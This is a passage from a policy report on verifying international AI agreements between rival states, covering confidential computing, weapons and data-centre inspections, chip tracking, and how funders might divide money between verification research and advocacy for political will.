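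Nobody has tested a containerised data centre of this kind against a hostile state, and Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative". It also depends on the shared facility for checking secret data, which doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues are not sure how to monitor such a place continuously without giving spies new openings. They also report that experts don't consider any civilian AI data centre today secure against a serious attack by a capable state.

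The scheme would also be hard to apply to AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send out or bring in data through them. Military AI that works with live sensors and communications might raise the same problem. At best, the scheme could first cover military computing such as training runs and the analysis of stored data.

### Why weapons are harder

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more optimistic about rules for data centres, which stay in one place. Drones move around and may be useless if an adversary understands their design.

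Inspectors could examine a weapon's hardware to check that the AI can't fire it. They would have to inspect every weapon of that type, and almost any design detail could help an adversary develop countermeasures. The owner might also get around the rule by having an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire. That would require a communication link, which an enemy could jam, so the rule would still limit what the weapon could do. Another method is to show that the weapon has too little computing power or memory to operate autonomously. Harack and colleagues think both checks are technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate them.

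If a treaty allows some AI models in weapons but bans others, inspectors also have to know which model is installed, and the owner could replace it after they leave. Engineers might build a weapon's computer so that it locks a model to that device and produces a fingerprint of it. Inspectors could then check the model later without reading it, perhaps even from wreckage after a battle. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that does this and say that several years of work might produce it. A stricter version, in which the device could never accept another model, would also block the frequent software updates that armed forces rely on.

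Rules about how an army uses a weapon are the hardest to verify. The weapon could record its decisions and send out cryptographic commitments to those records, and an independent body could check the records after the war. This would need little new technology, but someone would have to turn the laws of war into rules a computer could apply, or let human experts read the records and learn how the army fights. Keeping the full records on the weapon may take too much storage. If the army kept them elsewhere, inspectors would wonder whether they were genuine.

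Some weaknesses in weapons verification come directly from secrecy. Harack and colleagues say that hardware checks might become workable if someone could create ways to examine weapon designs privately. Other weaknesses, including software updates and the difficulty of applying the laws of war automatically, would remain even if the owner had nothing to hide. International practice is much less ambitious than these proposals. States generally check their own weapons against their own interpretation of the rules, and other countries see very little of the process.

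### Secrecy or freedom of action

The strongest support for the secrecy explanation comes from states that let rivals into military sites once they could protect the sensitive details. The United States and Russia did so under New START, admitting each other's inspectors to some of their most sensitive bases. Harack and colleagues also give ratings that fit this explanation, expecting verification to be most difficult where inspections would expose the most useful military information.

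New START limited weapons that both governments had already decided to limit. Harack and colleagues observe that rivals have placed important limits on nuclear weapons but not on most conventional arms, and they suggest that future limits will probably focus on the weapons that pose the greatest risks. They also judge from history that states are more willing to accept checks on what they build in peacetime than on how they use weapons. The reasons seem to include both secrecy and commanders' reluctance to accept legal constraints in a war.

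The evidence that governments want freedom of action is more recent and more specific to AI. The United States and China declined the A Coruña principles, even though these would have exposed almost nothing. The exemptions in European law apply to many duties that a government could meet without showing anything to a rival, and their official justification is about who has the authority to regulate defence. This does not prove that governments would keep the exemptions in a treaty where every rival gave them up, since a government may reject a one-sided rule and still accept a mutual one.

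States probably exempt military AI from international rules both to keep their freedom of action and to protect secrets, and the balance varies by rule. Freedom of action seems to better explain why states refuse voluntary principles. Secrecy matters more when a treaty would require inspectors to examine military computers or weapons.

A treaty proposal could let armed forces keep their work secret while preventing large training runs on their chips. A government worried mainly about secrets should find this much easier to accept than ordinary inspections, at least for large data centres that satellites can already see. A government that wanted to train its most powerful models in military facilities would still refuse. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed this to the other.

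Governments could also make future inspections easier without any new technology or agreement. Harack and colleagues advise them not to build AI data centres next to advanced weapons or the factories that make them, because inspectors checking the chips would see the weapons too. If governments put their largest clusters inside military bases now, they will have more secrets to protect when negotiations begin.

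## How much verification research should go to confidentiality tools

Governments can make verification easier without any research by keeping AI data centres away from weapons factories. Most other ways of making it easier take money and skilled engineers, and the field is short of both. A funder has to decide how to divide its money between protecting secrets and solving problems such as hidden chips and weak safety tests. It also has to ask whether the same money would do more good if advocates used it to persuade governments to want an agreement.

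### What researchers ask for

Harack and colleagues name seven areas where research would be particularly valuable. They don't sort the areas by purpose, so the classification in the right-hand column below is this report's own.

| Research area | Main problem |
|---|---|
| How well confidential computing resists extremely sophisticated attacks | Protecting secrets |
| Hardware that makes cryptographic commitments to network data | Protecting secrets |
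| A roadmap to a neutral, mutually verified data centre | Protecting secrets |
| Containerised data centres in undisclosed places | Protecting secrets |
| Methods of inspecting and monitoring data-centre hardware | Trusting the hardware |
| Checking finished chips, and making chips jointly | Trusting the hardware |
| Checking whether models, training data, code and AI outputs follow the rules | Judging compliance |

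The two hardware areas matter to both sides, because the Prover wants to know that a device won't leak and the Verifier wants to know that its readings are true. Researchers in the last area assume that a checking program can already read the data inside an enclave, and they study what it should look for. None of the seven areas concerns undeclared chips. For those, Harack and colleagues advise governments to expand their tracking of AI chips and of the equipment that makes them.

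The list leans towards confidentiality partly because Harack and colleagues planned for a hard case, a treaty that regulates secret military computing. A scheme that works there should also work in easier cases. A funder who expects the first treaty not to cover secret military work has little reason to copy the list's proportions. The number of items is also a poor guide to cost, since writing a roadmap for a shared data centre is far cheaper than manufacturing chips with a rival.

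The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the institute behind the proposed 16-chip limit, has different priorities. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400 research questions, grouped by four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team favours building an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and then using it to halt that work.

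The team gives eight headline questions for this scenario, and confidentiality tools are central to at most one of them: how governments can monitor the computing they know about. Others include which computing to monitor after a halt, how the computing needs of frontier models are changing, how to use controls on chips, and what to do in an emergency. The first question is about political will, specifically how to create a common understanding of the risks and win support for the Off Switch.

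The two lists differ mainly because MIRI's is meant for a halt, and verifying a halt requires less access to secret work than verifying rules for training runs that continue.

Engineers in the field lean further towards secrecy and hardware. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits met in Berkeley, California, for a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies. They largely agreed on a first version of a system in which the operator would declare its work and the Verifier would check it, using devices added to existing data centres and a group of computers that can send out very little data.

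The participants want to recruit chip designers, network and photonics engineers, cryptographers and hardware-security specialists, and some diplomats and arms control veterans. That mix suits a system for great powers that don't trust each other's chips. It would help less with finding hidden data centres, which depends more on customs records, satellite analysts and informants.

### Who does the work now

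There seems to be no published count of the people working on AI verification, let alone of those working on confidentiality. The Berkeley participants consider the field tiny and short of talent and money, though they were also recruiting. None of the 27 people who wrote the Oxford report lists a chip maker or an AI developer as an affiliation, which is a weakness for any plan that needs chip makers to add features to their products.

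Better figures exist for AI governance as a whole. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie cites a 2025 estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, that American AI governance has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie also cites an estimate that roughly 500 people at about 45 organisations do non-technical work on AI safety. Neither estimate shows how many of these people work on verification.

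The few known figures range from a few months of a small team's work for a demonstration network gateway to at least tens of millions of dollars for hardware-based checks between states.

Segerie gives a much lower figure for recruitment in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He reports that ML4Good, a one-week training programme he co-founded, spent about £9,000 for each additional full-time worker in AI safety. About 186 of the 340 former participants in its assessment now work in the field, and participants estimate that about half of that work would not be happening without the course. A one-week course can't teach someone to design network hardware or break into an enclave, but if finding people who already have those skills costs similarly little, recruitment would be a small part of the cost of a working system.

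Government and commercial work is even harder to count. Chip makers employ security engineers who improve enclaves for ordinary customers, and intelligence agencies presumably study rival data centres and the weaknesses of enclaves. A foundation that funds another paper on enclave security may therefore be adding to a large body of work, whereas almost no one else may be funding plans to investigate disputed test results.

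### The case for spending on political will instead

Segerie's post first appeared on LessWrong on 11 July 2026, according to the podcast listing of *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026). He argues that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures but don't apply them, because the people who make and enforce policy mostly don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. He therefore puts advocacy ahead of research.

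Segerie describes political will as the result of many individual changes of mind. At Level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 the policymaker is convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival, at Level 2 actively pushes for safety, and at Level 3 does so alone or at some sacrifice. The people who matter are the 100 or so who set direction and the 1,000 or so advisers, officials and journalists around them. Segerie doesn't think advocates can bypass these people and persuade a president directly, since a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views.

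He says the median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0. In the United States, 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI. He counts only about three at Level 3. He also cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

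He points to the screening of orders for synthetic DNA as evidence that knowledge isn't the constraint. Screening would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended it for years and the American government's AI plan mentions it, yet it still isn't mandatory. He also cites the non-profit SaferAI, whose highest overall rating for a company's risk management was 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would have scored 59%.

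Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions (7%) raised concerns such as losing control of AI. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but replied that only about ten submissions described the danger as a threat to human survival or human control of the future.

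Segerie also tries to put a value on political will, using risk estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it does now, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. In the comments, he wrote that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and that its size depended a lot on how well governments implemented the plan. Segerie changed the 7% figure to about 19% and replied that good implementation depends largely on political will.

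That reply is only partly convincing. Determined governments will hire better people and spend more, but determination can't make an untested device secure or reveal chips that nobody recorded. Segerie gives political will some of the credit that belongs to the people who prepared the inspections.

One objection Segerie considers is that advocacy is unnecessary if a disaster will eventually prompt governments to act. He answers that a disaster leads to regulation only if people already understand what it means. His example is the excitement over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It drew attention to cyber attacks in his meetings with ministers' staff, but the conversation went no further. He concedes that the episode may have raised awareness of cyber risk more than all of civil society combined. One commenter disagreed, arguing that laws about hypothetical dangers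 usually miss the real problem and that effective rules come only after something has gone wrong.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, worries that early regulation would lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks the disagreement is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, because frightened people may start new AI laboratories or join the race. Segerie partly agrees but replies that advocates now have clear requests to make.

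Ngo's objection is more serious for treaties than for domestic rules. An official in Washington or Beijing who becomes convinced that AI is extremely dangerous may conclude that his country has to develop it first, unless someone can show him how to check that the other side has stopped. Advocates would have a stronger case if they could point to a tested way to check. Segerie himself wants research that makes it easy for policymakers to say yes. His example is a shared library of safety techniques, but a confidentiality tool that made inspections less risky would also qualify.

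Commenters also questioned Segerie's treatment of officials' beliefs and public pressure as mostly separate channels. A reader pointed out that elected politicians want to be re-elected, so the public is one of the main influences on them. A professional lobbyist added that changing officials' minds is very hard when neither voters nor donors agree, and that research on which messages work makes each hour of advocacy more effective. Another reader doubted that current safety practices would be sufficient. Segerie replied that he had never claimed they would be enough for superintelligence, and that governments would find out by using them.

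Segerie considers the objection that political will may rise on its own, leaving verification as the bottleneck. He answers that this probably won't happen fast enough, and that basic verification is already good enough to get started. Basic verification is good enough for counting chips or limiting the connections between them, but not for an agreement that requires each side to run its secret tests on the other's secret models, because no tool for doing that has withstood a hostile state.

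His proposed remedy would barely affect verification. He wants the ratio of advocates to researchers in American AI governance to rise from 1:3.6 to 1:1, or even 3:1. On the figures he cites, an equal split would require about 73 researchers to become advocates. They could all come from the many governance researchers who do no verification work. Taking all 73 from verification would leave nobody to build anything, since that field's main workshop drew about 40 people.

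### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers make the choice between these uses of money clearer. Let w be the chance that rival governments want an agreement, c the chance that they can protect their secrets well enough, and o the chance that someone solves the other verification problems. If an agreement requires all three and they are independent, the chance of an agreement is w × c × o.

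| Change | Calculation | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Add 0.1 to w | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Add 0.1 to c | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.024 |
| Add 0.1 to o | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.025 |

An equal improvement in political will again looks far more valuable because political will starts lowest, but equal sums don't produce equal improvements. If the money that adds 0.1 to c would add only 0.02 to w, spending it on w makes the chance of agreement 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.024, the same as spending it on c. Spent on the other verification problems, the same money would have to add 0.08 to match that.

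These changes tie because each raises its factor by 20%. When factors are multiplied, the effect of spending depends on the percentage by which it raises a factor. Nobody has measured these percentages. Segerie cites a study of long doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, which found that ten minutes moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He takes this as a reason to repeat the message many times, but it is also a reason to expect that political will costs more to raise than its low starting point suggests.

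### Where multiplication misleads

Better tools might also raise political will (w), which the calculation holds fixed. Dario Amodei has said that he can imagine full restraint only if truly reliable verification is possible. JD Vance, the American vice-president, has asked whether China would stop too if the United States paused. If the work that adds 0.1 to c also adds 0.02 to w, the chance of agreement becomes 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0288, a gain of 0.0088. That is more than double the gain from c alone.

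The Berkeley participants, who have strong reasons to believe in this effect, disagreed about its size. Some thought verification would answer the most common argument for racing ahead. Others thought governments currently see more reward than risk in faster AI, and that a working inspection system wouldn't change that by itself. The test-ban record supports the second view, since seismology improved for decades before governments seriously sought a full ban.

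Strong political will can also make the tools less necessary, because governments that badly want an agreement may accept ordinary inspectors. Suppose w is still 0.1, but in 0.04 of that the governments would admit inspectors, so secrecy would no longer prevent an agreement. The chance of agreement is then (0.04 + 0.06 × 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.028. Adding 0.1 to c now raises that chance by only 0.0024, while adding 0.1 to o raises it by 0.007. If inspectors can replace the tools even part of the time, research on hidden chips and better tests becomes considerably more attractive. This makes little difference for agreements in which both sides have secrets in the same test, because inspectors can't replace the tools there.

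The third complication is that political will can change within weeks, as it did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but research can't be sped up to match. Segerie mentions a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the outcome depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. That leaves about three years from late 2026.

Harack and colleagues think full-scale checks on data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort, so a program aimed at 2029 would have to start before governments want it. Network devices could be ready far sooner than new chip features. Governments could also set up staff-based schemes, such as interviews, relatively quickly, though Harack and colleagues don't think these are reliable enough to support an agreement on their own.

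If a political opening lasts a year, a funder who waits for it could still get a network device built, but not a new generation of chips. This is a reason to start slow work early, provided it will still be useful when the opening comes. Equipment designed for today's chips may be obsolete by then, but knowledge of how attackers defeat enclaves and working relationships between engineers in rival countries should last longer. The Berkeley participants found almost no one in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, and a grant could not create that community in a month.

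Keeping chip records may be the most urgent work of all, although it has nothing to do with confidentiality tools. Every chip that leaves a factory without a record adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find, and lost records are hard to reconstruct. Designing a better enclave is less urgent because a laboratory can do it almost as easily in 2029 as in 2027.

Advocacy takes time too, since Segerie argues that advocates have to prepare before a disaster happens. His figures also suggest that political will could grow faster than research. The number of members of Congress who talk about advanced AI in the terms he counts has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. At that pace, it would rise from 40 to all 535 members in about 21 months. The growth will slow long before that, and politicians risk little by talking about a danger. But if even part of it became real support for limits,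 that support would arrive before new chip features could.

### What customers will pay for without a treaty

A treaty budget doesn't need to pay for basic confidential computing, because commercial customers already give chip makers a reason to sell it. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, for example, wants to know that the company can't read its patients' records. Harack and colleagues expect confidential computing to become more widely available.

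Customers may also pay for proof that an AI provider is running the model it promised rather than a cheaper one. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy and compare the answers. If the weights are secret, customers need a trusted third party or a report from the hardware, which is close to what a treaty Verifier would need. Governments that depend on foreign-owned computers for power grids or hospitals might want similar guarantees.

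But commercial buyers have no reason to pay for defences against a government that owns the building and can dismantle the machines, or for a chip that both American and Chinese engineers have inspected. Other verification problems are often similar, with existing demand for only part of the work.

| Work | What others have reason to fund | What only a treaty needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Keeping customers' data from the cloud operator | Evidence that it holds against a government that owns the machines |
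| Checks on which model is running | Assurance for paying customers | A method that two rival governments both accept |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Testing by developers and national institutes | Secret tests that the other side accepts as fair |
| Chip tracking | Enforcement of export controls | A shared count that includes each government's own chips |
| Mutually verified data centre | Very little | The whole facility |

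Public and charitable money is therefore best spent on the work in the right-hand column. Harack and colleagues already focus on this in their first research area, where they want to know how well confidential computing withstands extremely sophisticated attackers rather than ordinary criminals. They also suggest bug bounties, repeated contests that pay people for finding flaws in a design, which need no treaty or diplomatic permission. A bounty open to engineers in both countries would be a small first step towards joint testing by rival states, which no company would organise for its own customers.

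Commercial demand doesn't always help. Chip makers keep their designs secret from competitors, and Harack and colleagues say this secrecy makes it extremely difficult to prove that a verification feature has no hidden purpose. More sales of chips with secret designs could therefore make enclaves common without making them any more acceptable to Beijing.

### What each assumption implies for the budget

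Chip records deserve funding under almost every assumption, because nearly all proposed limits depend on knowing where the chips are. How much funding confidentiality tools deserve depends on which agreement governments might want, how soon they might want it, and whether a demonstration of the tools would change what they want.

If the next agreement is modest, confidentiality tools should get a small share of verification research. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate possible misuse, and they don't expect five more years of research to change that rating. They consider joint detection of AI emergencies unverifiable today and perhaps verifiable after five years. The incident channel between the United States and China lacks agreed definitions more than it lacks tools.

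If governments want to stop large training runs altogether, most of the research money should go to finding chips, tracking new ones and responding quickly to violations. MIRI's headline questions are a reasonable guide to the rest. Confidentiality tools would still help with clusters that keep running existing models, and with governments that want a halt but won't let foreigners read their code.

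**If large training runs continue under agreed conditions,** confidentiality tools should receive the largest share of verification research funding. Most of that money should go to work that only a treaty would require, such as having well-equipped teams try to break secure enclaves, developing hardware that both sides can examine, and designing the shared data centre. Research on the tests should come second, since secure hardware can't improve a poor test.

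If a treaty must cover military computing, the share for confidentiality should be larger still. But a funder should first spend a little money to find out whether armed forces would accept even cryptographic commitments that don't reveal their data. Interviews with retired officers and officials in several countries would cost far less than a containerised data centre, and might show that nobody would ever use such a centre.

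If a chance to negotiate an agreement could come within a year or two, perhaps after a serious accident, speed matters most. Funders should pay for network devices, tested inspection routines and plans for interviewing staff, and leave new chip features to the chip makers. A crude system that inspectors can install in months would be more useful than a more refined one that isn't ready in time for the negotiations.

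If political will is many years away and tools won't affect it, most of the money should go to advocacy, as long as advocacy raises w by a larger percentage than research would raise c or o. A small verification budget should be spent on keeping a core of specialists employed, and not on hardware that will be obsolete before anyone needs it.

If a working tool would make governments more willing to reach an agreement, funders should pay early for the public trial suggested in the section on recent diplomacy, then base later spending on how the two governments respond. Serious participation would justify spending more on confidentiality tools. If the system survived the attacks in the trial and neither government showed interest, funders should move money from engineering to persuasion.
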